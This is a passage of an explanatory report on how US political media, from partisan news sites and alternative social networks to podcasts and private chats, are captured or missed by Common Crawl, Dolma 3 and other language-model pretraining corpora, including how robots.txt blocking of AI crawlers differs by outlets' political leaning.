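# How Fragmented Political Media Are Represented in the Pretraining Data of Language Models

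## What is pretraining data, and why does it matter where political talk takes place?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers train it to do this on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the public web, called pretraining data. The model's information about gun owners, union organizers or the audience of a partisan podcast also comes largely from this data. In the United States, which most of the research covers, political talk now takes place in newspapers, partisan sites, small social networks, private groups, podcasts and video. Much of it never becomes text on an open web page, so a developer who copies the web will miss it.

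### Learning to predict the next token

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then takes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. After "Congress voted last night to repeal the death", one likely continuation is "penalty". Another is "tax", because American opponents of the estate tax call it the death tax.

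Suppose the next word in the real sentence was "tax", and the model had given that token a probability of 0.02. The training procedure scores the error as the negative logarithm of the probability, which is about 3.9 here and would have been about 1.2 at a probability of 0.30. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.) It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that "tax" becomes slightly more probable in similar contexts. Through such adjustments over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and facts, but also which people say "death tax" and what else they tend to say. A model trained on little conservative writing would have fewer examples from which to learn those political associations.

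This first and longest stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which only continues text. If given a question, a base model may answer it or may write more questions, since lists of questions also appear on the web. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, where they train it further on example answers, pairs of answers in which one is better, and tasks with checkable results.

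The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, has published an unusually full account of how it trained its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the larger reasoning model took about 56 days, with nine spent on post-training and the rest on the base model. The base model learned first from 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text, then from 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material in a short stage called midtraining, and finally from long documents. Post-training can greatly change how a model talks about politics, but it probably uses too little text to teach the model from scratch what a political community thinks.

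### From the crawl to the corpus

A corpus is a collection of text used for training. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies their content) has been filling a free public archive since 2008. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), the crawler gives priority to domains that many other sites link to, so the archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech in the archive so that people can study it, and leaves the cleaning to whoever builds a corpus.

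Dolma 3, the corpus used to pretrain Olmo 3, went through the usual steps. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, containing 252.6 billion documents, none newer than the end of 2024. Software extracted the readable text from each page and dropped the surrounding code. Filters, the rules and classifiers that decide which pages stay, then removed pages from a list of spam and adult sites, very long or short pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion documents. The next step was deduplication, the removal of copies. Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others. After the team had also removed near-copies and repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents remained.

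One classifier then sorted these documents into 24 topics, including politics, and another scored how closely each resembled text the team considered good. The last step, mixing, sets how much of each kind of text goes into the final corpus. The team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and used the results to predict which mixture would score best. The chosen mixture had a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. Within each topic, the team also favored pages that the second classifier scored highly. In their example, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. The share of politics resulted from a search for good scores on tests of skills such as coding, mathematics and question answering, and nobody had to decide how much political text to include or whose.

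The finished mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl supply 76% of them, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%, with mathematics making up nearly all the rest. The mix includes about 3.15 billion web documents, or one for every eighty in the original crawl. Duplicates and pages in other languages account for much of what was removed. None of its sources is a social network, so social media posts can enter only if Common Crawl copied them as web pages.

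The first Dolma corpus, by contrast, included only one social-media source, Reddit. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) report that Reddit posts made up about 3% of its three trillion tokens. They also object to the term "quality filter" because, they argue, such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological".

The same few corpora recur in research on political text. The token counts for the three oldest come from Soldaini and colleagues.

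- C4 (2020) has 175 billion tokens, which Google researchers filtered from Common Crawl to train a model named T5.
- The Pile (2020) has 387 billion tokens from a mixture of web pages, books, papers and other sources. Several early open models, such as GPT-J and Pythia, learned from it.
- RefinedWeb (2023) is the web corpus of the Falcon models. It comes entirely from Common Crawl, and its public part has 580 billion tokens.
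- FineWeb (2024) is a later and much larger selection from Common Crawl, by the company Hugging Face.
- Dolma 3 (2025) is the corpus whose construction the preceding paragraphs follow.
- Dolmino 3 (2025) is its higher-quality companion for midtraining: 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, question-and-answer text and selected web pages. Reddit reappears here, rewritten as question-and-answer flashcards, at 5.9% of the tokens.

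Leading commercial developers disclose little about their corpora. Soldaini and colleagues noted in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had not revealed even the size of their corpora. At the end of 2025, Ettinger and colleagues similarly complained that the leading models with downloadable parameters still came without their pretraining data. So we can only infer that findings about open corpora apply to the most widely used assistants. This inference has some support, because the makers of Dolma copied what they knew of industry practice so that outsiders could study models built in private. But companies can also license newspaper archives or use data from platforms they own, and outsiders rarely know how much.

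### Where Democrats and Republicans get their news

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,166 U.S. adults in August 2026. Its *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 59% get news from social media at least sometimes, 34% from email newsletters and 32% from podcasts. Television still reaches 63%. AI chatbots provide news to 15%, up from 9% a year earlier, so models trained on these media are becoming news sources themselves. Pew's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* adds that 21% of adults, and 38% of those under 30, regularly get news from influencers, meaning people with a large social media following who often post about news or politics.

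Republicans and Democrats hardly differ in any of this. Podcasts reach 34% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats, and social media reach 60% of each. (Pew counts independents with the party they lean toward.) The parties do differ in which outlets they use. Shearer, Eddy and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources*, asked 9,482 adults which of 30 outlets they regularly get news from. The table gives the shares for a selection of these outlets.

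| Outlet | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 57% | 18% |
| ABC News | 27% | 46% |
| NBC News | 24% | 47% |
| CBS News | 22% | 39% |
| CNN | 20% | 48% |
| Newsmax | 15% | 1% |
| The Daily Wire | 12% | 2% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 12% | 16% |
| Tucker Carlson Network | 9% | 1% |
| The Washington Post | 7% | 18% |
| Politico | 4% | 12% |
| The Atlantic | 1% | 10% |

Republicans cluster around one outlet, while Democrats use many. After Fox News and the broadcast networks, the next large source for Republicans is a podcast, The Joe Rogan Experience, at 22%. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), a newer poll with a different method, found the same pattern. In the past month, 58% of Republicans had used Fox News, and fewer than 25% had used any other single outlet. These figures describe audiences, not the slant of what an outlet publishes, which Shearer and colleagues do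 not try to measure.

Alternative platforms, social networks that present themselves as replacements for mainstream ones, have small audiences. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 2% of adults regularly get news on Rumble, 2% on Truth Social and 1% on Bluesky, compared with 40% on Facebook and 34% on YouTube. But their audiences are politically lopsided. About 5% of Republicans get news on Truth Social, compared with 1% of Democrats. In the YouGov poll, it was the social platform Republicans trusted most and Democrats trusted least. Reddit is more popular with Democrats, 12% of whom regularly got news there in Pew's August 2025 survey, compared with 7% of Republicans. This matters because Reddit is the only social network that Dolma drew on directly.

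The surveys don't show whether a text corpus leaves out more of the political media Democrats use or more of what Republicans use. The text format may favor Democrats, because several of their outlets, such as The New York Times, The Atlantic and The Washington Post, are written publications, while Rogan and Carlson mostly talk. Pew Research Center also found that among people who get news from podcasts, 31% of Republicans trust it more than news from elsewhere, about twice the Democratic share. But the Mozilla Foundation points out that The New York Times and Facebook block Common Crawl from most or all of their pages. Facebook is the most common social-media source of news for both parties. Measured by audience size, Facebook and spoken news are probably larger gaps than Truth Social, but small platforms may matter more than their audience figures suggest if the aim is to capture distinct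 ways of talking about politics.

### From an opinion to a model

For an opinion to end up in a model, someone has to hold it and write it down. A crawler then has to be able to reach the text and collect it, filters have to keep it, and the model has to learn from what remains. A political group can become underrepresented or overrepresented at each of these steps.

Some political talk never reaches the pretraining data because nobody writes it down. A podcast with millions of listeners yields no text until someone publishes a transcript. News surveys measure who reads and listens, not who writes, and a few prolific posters can write most of a forum's text while most of its members write none. A crawler that starts with heavily linked sites will favor established outlets, whatever their politics. When developers then mix the sources into a training set, they may include one page seven times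 and another not at all. If a community writes in slang that appears nowhere else, the model may learn little from its text even when it is included, because there are too few examples.

These effects multiply. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, but B publishes half as much text as A. If a crawler collects B's text at two thirds the rate of A's, and filters keep the collected text at three quarters the rate, the corpus will contain a quarter as much text from B as from A (½ × ⅔ × ¾ = ¼), even though no single step reduces B's text relative to A's by more than half. Gains and losses can also cancel out. A corpus could contain equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text even if nearly everything one right-leaning community wrote was lost, because text from a few large conservative outlets made up the difference. An audit that counts only left and right would miss this loss.

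### Three meanings of "represented"

People may mean different things when they ask whether a model represents conservatives or socialists. They may be asking about presence, meaning whether the corpus contains text that members of the group wrote. They may be asking about understanding, meaning whether the model can follow the group's language and correctly predict what its members believe and why. Or they may be asking about fair treatment, such as whether the model's answers state the group's case as well as the opposing one.

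Because models learn from examples, they often represent a political group more accurately when it appears more in their training data, but not always. A corpus might hold thousands of articles about Truth Social users and very few posts by them. A model trained on it would learn how journalists describe those users but might still predict the users' opinions badly. Conversely, a small movement with a few long, careful manifestos online might be easier to learn than a large one whose members mostly trade jokes.

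A model can also understand a political view without treating it fairly. It could imitate an anti-immigration activist convincingly on request and yet, because of its post-training, attach a warning to every argument for lower immigration and none to the arguments against it. Adding a million forum posts to the pretraining data would not necessarily remove those warnings. Researchers can count documents or test a model's predictions against a survey, but people of different politics will disagree about whether the warnings are unfair.

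## Which political platforms and communities can a crawler reach?

To copy a political post, a crawler has to know the page's address, get the page without logging in, and arrive while the post is still up. Newspaper articles usually meet these conditions unless the publisher blocks crawlers, while WhatsApp messages never do. Most other places where people talk politics fall in between, and access to the biggest social networks depends on who owns the crawler.

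### How Common Crawl picks its pages

Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month. Its software picks pages from a database of known addresses. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the database held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023. Each crawl includes only a fraction of these. Common Crawl counts 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl.

The addresses come from links on public pages and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that many sites publish for search engines, as Stegrell and Nagel explain in *Mixture of questions* (2023), an exchange on Common Crawl's mailing list. The database limits how many addresses it keeps for each domain because the crawler could never fetch every page of a large site, according to an earlier post by Sebastian Nagel, Common Crawl's main crawl engineer (*Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, 2022). The database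 also drops any address that the crawlers haven't come across for 13 months.

Both this limit and the number of pages the crawler finally takes depend on how well other sites link to the domain. Common Crawl measures this by harmonic centrality. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

where the sum runs over every other domain u, and d(u, v) is the smallest number of links that lead from u to v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1 to v's score, and a domain two links away adds ½. A domain from which no chain of links leads to v adds nothing.

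In an invented example, 1,000 domains link to a newspaper and another million are two links away. The newspaper scores 1,000 + 1,000,000/2 = 501,000. If it links to a small forum that no other site links to, the forum scores 1 + 1,000/2 + 1,000,000/3, or about 334,000. That single link gives the forum about two-thirds of the newspaper's score. By contrast, 500 partisan sites that all link to one another but get no links from outside would score only 499 each. Isolation therefore lowers a political community's score more than small size does. Notoriety probably raises it, because a link counts the same whether its author recommends the site or denounces it.

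Google's PageRank, a better-known measure, gives more weight to links from important pages. Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality because it is harder than PageRank for spammers to inflate with artificial links.

Coverage therefore varies widely between domains. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million domains, an average of about 60 pages per domain. Wikipedia supplies roughly 3.7 million pages to a crawl, by an estimate in a Search Engine Journal article. The personal site of the article's author supplied two pages in August 2025 and 55 in July 2026. Many domains supply no pages at all. Common Crawl's map of links for April to June 2026 contains 121.1 million domains, more than three times as many as the June crawl captured, although some of those domains may hold only images or code.

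The crawler also revisits pages it has already copied. Only 479 million of the pages in the June crawl were new to Common Crawl, so more than three quarters were repeats. The Mozilla Foundation's 2024 report put the share of repeats at about half.

A low count in one month's crawl doesn't prove that Common Crawl has missed most of a site. As Common Crawl (2026) explains, the crawler returns less and less often to pages that never change, so an old forum thread may be missing from this year's crawls but still be in the archive from 2019. Developers can therefore collect a good deal of text from a thinly sampled site by combining many crawls, as Dolma 3 does with 104. This works only for sites that last, since a campaign forum that closes after six months can appear in only about six monthly crawls.

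Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2026), writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset should be "representative of the open web". According to the staff Baack interviewed for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), it wasn't in 2023. In those interviews, which the Mozilla Foundation published at greater length, the director at the time defended the small size of the crawls, arguing that collecting ten times as many pages would mean including lower-ranked pages and more junk. Keeping the crawls small is a reasonable defense against spam, but a forum for union electricians may have as few inbound links as a spam page and be left out too.

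A community's choice of host also affects how easily the crawler reaches its site. The crawler applies a domain's score to all of the domain's pages, so a new blog on a popular hosting service probably benefits from links to the service's other blogs. The same blog at its own address would start with no links. Political groups that leave a large platform or are banned from it lose this advantage. Hugging Face analyzed the April 2026 crawl and found blog hosts at the top of the list of domains by page count.

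### What the crawler leaves behind

Common Crawl mainly stores HTML, the code that contains a web page's text. Hugging Face counted about 90% of the files in the April 2026 crawl as HTML. Most of Common Crawl's crawls keep almost no images, audio or video, so an hour of political talk on video may leave only a title and a short description.

Many modern sites also send the browser a nearly empty page, then load the posts with JavaScript code that runs in the browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, according to Relevant Audience's *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit*, so it saves the nearly empty page and misses the posts, even if they are public.

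Common Crawl cuts off the ends of very long pages. Until March 2025 it kept only the first mebibyte of each file (about a million characters of plain English text), and since then it has kept the first 5 mebibytes. This should rarely affect news articles, but a page with thousands of comments could exceed the old limit once its code is counted.

The Mozilla Foundation points out that Common Crawl also misses pages that people link to only on Facebook or another network that blocks its crawler. A local activist's public website may therefore never enter the database of addresses if all its readers come through a Facebook group.

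### X, Facebook and Reddit

X, formerly Twitter, lists storing its data to train AI models as "Prohibited (except Grok)" in its developer guidance. Grok is the model made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which acquired X in 2025. X added the training ban to its developer terms in June 2025. Vidonne's *X ban using its content or API* (2025) suggests that X wanted to protect the competitive value of the posts for its own models. X might also sell access to chosen partners, a possibility that TechBriefly's *X bans AI training on platform content* (2025) also raises.

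X's 2026 terms forbid crawling "in any form, for any purpose" without prior written consent, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in terms of service, quotes a penalty in the January 2026 terms of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million within 24 hours. At that rate, a billion posts would cost $15 million. If the average post were 30 tokens long, they would yield 30 billion tokens, about half a percent of Dolma 3. A university or nonprofit probably could not afford that penalty. A large AI company could, but it would still be breaking the terms.

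X's terms dated October 9, 2026, which ConductAtlas also quotes, give the company a license to train its own models on what users post. The terms don't specify how much of Grok's training text comes from X.

Facebook blocks Common Crawl through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may collect from a website. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl follows it. Posts in private groups would be out of reach anyway, because only members can see them. Meta, which owns Facebook, has said that it trains its own models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, which should exclude arguments in a private neighborhood group. A public post on a politician's Facebook page, however, may well be in Meta's training data even though it is in no open corpus.

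Open corpora such as Dolma already contain Reddit data, and people can read most of the site's forums without an account. By June 2025, Reddit had started charging for access to data it used to leave open. TechBriefly reports that Reddit had made an AI training deal with Google, had a policy of blocking AI crawlers, and had sued Anthropic, alleging that the company's crawlers had accessed the site more than 100,000 times since July 2024. These measures don't remove the copies already in circulation, so developers of open models may keep using older political discussions from Reddit, while licensees can get current ones.

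Private access makes it harder to generalize from open corpora to commercial models. Baack notes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, so even their copies of the open web differ from Common Crawl's. A community that is nearly absent from Dolma 3 could be well represented in Grok's training data if its members post on X, or in Google's if they post on Reddit, but outsiders can't inspect either dataset to find out.

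### 4chan, Parler, Gab and Truth Social

4chan, an anonymous message board, has no login wall. Mississippi State University's *4chan* (2022) describes 49 English-language boards where people can post without an account. But a crawler has limited time to collect each thread. Once a thread goes quiet, 4chan archives it briefly or not at all and deletes it within seven days, according to *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020).

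Common Crawl is poorly suited to boards whose threads disappear quickly. It finds new addresses mainly through the previous month's crawl, a small extra crawl just before the main one, and sitemaps. A thread discovered last month will usually be gone by the time the crawler returns. Even a thread found in the small extra crawl may disappear before the crawler reaches it, since the main crawl of June 2026 ran from June 2 to June 18. Common Crawl can still copy whatever is on a board's front page when the crawler visits, or copies of old threads on other sites, but it will miss nearly everything else.

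Researchers who want 4chan's text therefore collect it themselves. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* released a dataset of 134.5 million posts from the board /pol/, short for "Politically Incorrect", written between June 2016 and November 2019. A developer later trained a language model on it. Nobody could legally share a comparable set of posts from X today without X's permission. X's guidance limits redistribution to 1.5 million posts in 30 days, so sharing 134.5 million would take over seven years.

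Sometimes a whole platform disappears. Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, opened in August 2018. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Apple and Google removed its app from their stores and Amazon stopped hosting the website. By then, Aliapoulios, Bevensee and colleagues (2021), in *An Early Look at the Parler Online Social Network*, had saved 98.5 million posts and 84.5 million comments by about 4 million users. They collected them through Parler's API, an interface through which programs request data directly, rather than by copying web pages. Only about 7% of the 13.25 million accounts were private, so anyone who knew how to use the API could collect most of Parler. A developer who relied on monthly web crawls could capture some of it only during the two and a half years before the site went offline.

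Gab, an older network of the same kind, nearly met the same end. Aliapoulios and colleagues report that several companies tried to cut off its services after the 2018 Tree of Life synagogue shooting, which nearly removed it from the web for a time. Gab survived, but such interruptions break the links that crawlers follow back to a site. The platforms most exposed to these shutdowns have often been those that accepted people banned elsewhere. Much of the Parler and Gab discussion that web crawls missed was right-wing, but we can't infer from this whether right-wing text is scarce overall.

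Posts on Truth Social can enter a corpus secondhand. News outlets constantly quote Donald Trump's posts there, so a crawler that copies their articles also copies the quotations. Even if the crawler could open every page on the site, Trump's posts would have thousands of extra copies elsewhere, unlike those of ordinary users. A model trained on this data might imitate Trump's posts quite well while having seen very little of how his supporters talk to one another.

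### Group chats, video and podcasts

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, and even its owner, Meta, can't read them in transit. The messages also have no public web address, so text from a WhatsApp group enters a corpus only if a member copies it somewhere public. Discord, where communities run their own servers, requires an account to read conversations, so a crawler that doesn't log in can't reach them.

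Anyone can read Telegram's public channels, where one author posts to many readers, and recent posts often appear on an ordinary web page. Posts in private groups and chats don't. A crawler is therefore more likely to collect what a movement's leaders broadcast than what their followers say back. The same is probably true of Facebook, for those with access to its public posts, because a movement's official page is open while its members' group is closed.

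Podcasts and videos on platforms such as Rumble are mostly speech, which a crawler that collects text can't capture. It can copy titles, episode descriptions and any comments that are part of the page, which may total a few hundred words for a three-hour interview. A transcript published as a web page is as likely to be crawled as any other page of similar rank. A company can also transcribe the recordings with speech-recognition software, if it has the right to use them or is willing to take the legal risk. The training data of commercial models may therefore include podcasts that Common Crawl doesn't supply.

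### Reader comments under articles

Comment sections are one place where ordinary people's political writing does appear on pages that a crawler visits. As part of a study of data security, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how many crawled pages contain comments. They searched the code of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for traces of known comment systems and found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

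The next step was text extraction, in which some software discards comments along with menus and other clutter. To measure this loss, Graf and colleagues replaced the real comments in their stored copies with short test passages. The software used for Dolma 3 kept 71.9% of them. They then applied Dolma 3's filters to the extracted pages, and 7.2% of the pages with natural comments passed.

About 0.18% of all crawled pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.072) have comments and remain after extraction and filtering. In the sample, that is roughly 6,200 pages with comments, 4,400 after extraction and 320 after filtering.

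The filters work on whole pages and remove most pages of every kind, so it would be wrong to conclude that they single out comments. Language accounts for much of the loss. Burns, who works at Common Crawl, puts English at roughly 41% of a recent crawl, so an English-only filter removes more than half the pages before any quality filtering. The 0.18% is a share of the crawl, not of the finished corpus. If pages with comments passed the filters at the same rate as other pages, about 2.4% of the pages in the finished corpus would include reader comments (0.034 × 0.719). For comparison, Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

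The true figure could be higher or lower. The search for known comment systems would miss a newspaper that built its own, and a page with two comments counts the same as a page with two thousand. Graf and colleagues also didn't sort the pages by subject, so comments under recipes and product reviews count as much as comments about immigration. The study therefore doesn't measure how much political argument crawlers collect, or from which side.

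### Partisan sites in the 2023 ranking of C4

In April 2023, The Washington Post ranked the websites in C4, Google's filtered version of a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. The Russian state outlet RT ranked 65th, the right-wing site Breitbart 159th, the anti-immigration site VDARE 993rd, and the white supremacist forum Stormfront 27,505th. Typical coverage, such as Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*, treated these rankings as alarmingly high.

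According to Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, the Allen Institute for AI had recreated C4 and gave the Post's reporters a list of all 15.7 million domains in it. The reporters merged the mobile and foreign-language versions of each site, then ranked the sites by tokens, a measure of how much text each had supplied. The ranking shows which sites had text in the corpus and which of two sites supplied more.

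A high rank doesn't establish that RT or Breitbart supplied much text. Google Patents, in first place, made up 0.46% of all tokens, and The New York Times, in fourth, only 0.06%. On Soldaini and colleagues' count of 175 billion tokens, the Times supplied about 105 million. RT and Breitbart, which ranked lower, must each have supplied less. The top 1,000 sites together held just 8% of the tokens, so nearly all the text came from millions of lower-ranked sites. Stormfront, though ranked only 27,505th, was still in the top 0.2% of sites. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, made up 0.00004% of the tokens, or some 70,000, which is about as much text as a short novel.

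A high rank doesn't mean that a site contributed much political opinion. Two of the largest sites in C4 held voter registration records from Colorado and Florida, which consist of names and addresses. The rank alone also doesn't show why a site contributed as much or as little text as it did. If C4 contains little text from 4chan, the crawler may have missed the deleted threads, C4's filter for obscene words may have removed the pages, or both. When a newspaper article quotes Breitbart, the quoted passage counts toward the newspaper.

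The ranking is even more loosely linked to any particular model's pretraining data. Gizmodo reports that Meta took 15% of the pretraining data for its first LLaMA model from C4 and 67% from other Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020. The same sites may have ranked quite differently in those snapshots. The ranking also describes the web as it was in April 2019, when Parler was eight months old and Truth Social did not exist.

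## Who blocks AI crawlers, and does that tilt the data?

When Common Crawl took the 2019 snapshot behind C4, few news sites had reason to block its crawler. Since the summer of 2023, many have added rules against AI crawlers. Mainstream and highly factual outlets do this far more often than partisan ones, and right-leaning outlets almost never do. In FineWeb, the share of text from partisan sites has risen since 2020 by about as much as blocking could explain, but no study has shown that blocking caused the rise.

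### How a site excludes one crawler and admits another

A robots.txt file consists of groups of rules, each under the name of a crawler. A newspaper might publish these:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, and the slash after "Disallow" closes the whole site to it. OAI-SearchBot, which gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results, may copy everything. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file doesn't name, and those crawlers need only avoid one folder. To exclude a new AI crawler without excluding Google's search engine, a publisher has to learn the crawler's name and add it to the file. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found three newspaper sites that each exclude 54 AI crawlers by name.

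AI companies run separate crawlers for different purposes. Training crawlers, such as GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collect text for future models. Search crawlers index pages so that a chatbot can look things up, and crawlers such as ChatGPT-User fetch a single page to help answer a user's question. A site that blocks only GPTBot may therefore still turn up in ChatGPT's answers, and blocking only ChatGPT-User may not keep a site out of the next model's pretraining data.

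Google-Extended is a name publishers can list in robots.txt to keep their pages out of Gemini, Google's model, without losing their place in search results. It isn't a separate crawler, and Google's ordinary crawler does the copying. CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, matters most for open corpora such as FineWeb, because a site that blocks every AI company by name but not CCBot can still enter those corpora through Common Crawl. The blocked companies can also take the same text from Common Crawl's archive.

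These purposes sometimes overlap. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) lists a Meta crawler that collects pages for both training and indexing, so a publisher can't block one use and allow the other. If OpenAI trains on its users' conversations, a page that ChatGPT-User fetched for someone could also end up in the training data, even if the site had blocked OpenAI's training crawler.

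Some publishers treat training crawlers and search crawlers differently. FT Strategies, the consulting arm of the Financial Times, checked the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers on July 14, 2026. It found that 39 fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, while only 16 fully blocked its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. All 70 left at least part of their site open to Google's search crawler. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) compared how 9,611 news and media publishers treated the training and search crawlers of the same company. Among highly factual outlets, the share restricting the training crawler was 18 percentage points higher than the share restricting the search crawler. Among the least factual outlets, the difference was 4 points.

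Blocking the crawlers that fetch pages for answers can quickly change what a chatbot cites. The BBC blocks AI crawlers. *Revealed*, a research summary from the London think tank IPPR, reports that ChatGPT draws more on the right-leaning broadcaster GB News than on the BBC. Tobitt (2026) notes in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands led by BBC* that the AI search engine Perplexity widely cites the BBC anyway. Neither finding shows how much BBC text is in a model's pretraining data.

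### How blocking spread after 2023

On August 7, 2023, OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, and instructions for blocking it. By the end of that year, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford. The share was 79% in the United States and 20% in both Mexico and Poland. Newspapers and magazines blocked them more often (57%) than broadcasters (48%) or outlets that began online (31%).

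Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used archived robots.txt files to follow the trend into 2025. They took their sites from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which rates outlets for political bias and factual accuracy. In September 2023, 23% of the sites they classed as reputable news excluded at least one AI crawler from the whole site. That share rose to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

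The figures for CCBot are more relevant to open corpora. The share of reputable sites blocking it rose from about 5% in September 2023 to 48% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites rose from 1% to 3%. A corpus built from snapshots of the early 2020s therefore predates nearly all of this blocking, unlike one built from recent snapshots.

### Neutral outlets block most, right-leaning outlets least

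The most detailed study of blocking and politics is *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). They collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in August and September 2025. Of these sites, 10.6% blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked CCBot. Blocking was more common among popular sites, and 25.2% of the top thousand blocked GPTBot. Shopping sites, which usually want as many visitors as possible, rarely did (4.0%).

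They then looked at 3,668 news outlets with MBFC ratings and found that 34.2% blocked GPTBot. As a check that didn't depend on those ratings, they also examined about 15,200 domains of all kinds, classified by who shares them.

| Classification | Group | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaning (MBFC) | Neutral | 58.0% |
| | Left | 19.6% |
| | Right | 4.1% |
| Factual reporting (MBFC) | High | 55.4% |
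| | Mixed | 8.4% |
| | Low | 3.7% |
| Audience (links on Twitter) | Balanced | 18.5% |
| | Hyperpartisan left | 7.3% |
| | Hyperpartisan right | 7.0% |

The audience scores come from earlier work by Robertson and colleagues, who matched half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registration records. A domain scores −1 if only Democrats shared links to it, +1 if only Republicans did, and 0 if equal proportions of both did. A formula that fits this description is

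s = (r − d) / (r + d)

where r is the proportion of Republicans who shared the domain and d the proportion of Democrats. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call a domain hyperpartisan if its score is at least 0.5 in either direction. By this formula, that means members of one party were at least three times as likely to share it.

This is a fairly low bar for calling a site hyperpartisan. With the audience shares from Pew's 2025 survey, the same formula gives Fox News 0.52, CNN −0.41 and The Atlantic −0.82. The actual scores will differ because following an outlet isn't the same as tweeting its links, but a site can evidently count as hyperpartisan without publishing anything extreme. Many of these sites probably aren't news outlets either. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the text of hyperpartisan domains. The pairs for the left included "NIH" with "grants",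 "Yale" with "student" and "union" with "workers", and those for the right included "Jesus" with "God" and "pro" with "life". Universities, unions and churches would all produce such text.

In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, 2.6% of balanced domains and 3.0% of skewed ones excluded CCBot, so the difference between the center and the two sides emerged after that.

In other studies, factually reliable sites were also more likely to restrict AI crawlers. Zhu found that 47% of highly factual outlets restrict at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of the least factual. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites do so. Their percentages exclude sites with no robots.txt file, which are more common among misinformation sites. Across all working sites, the figures are 57.8% and 6.7%. Popularity explains some of the gap, but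 the gap remains among less popular sites. All of these comparisons rely on MBFC's ratings, so any error in those ratings would affect them all.

A site can also block crawlers without a robots.txt rule, by having its server refuse to send pages to a crawler that identifies itself. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name ClaudeBot, and misinformation sites refused about as often (25.6%) as reputable ones (24.8%). Under another Anthropic name, 10.2% of misinformation sites and 18.0% of reputable sites refused. Almost none of the misinformation sites that refused both names had a matching rule in robots.txt. Counts of robots.txt rules therefore understate how often misinformation sites block crawlers, at least Anthropic's.

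Some outlets have a political reason to allow AI crawlers. Tani (2024), in *AI companies freeze out partisan media*, reports that the conservative Daily Wire let them in partly so that AI wouldn't have "all of the same biases as the establishment press." But two other conservative outlets, The Daily Caller and the Washington Examiner, blocked them. Money is another reason to allow crawlers. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Zhao and Berman found in an updated version of their paper that publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking. A newspaper with subscribers and an archive to sell may accept that loss more easily than a site that depends on advertising.

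### Why studies disagree about the left

A second study, published in February 2026, seems to contradict the finding that left-leaning outlets block much less than neutral ones. PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it from Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm in Washington. Page Gardner, a campaign consultant, founded both commissioning organizations and used the results to call for AI regulation.

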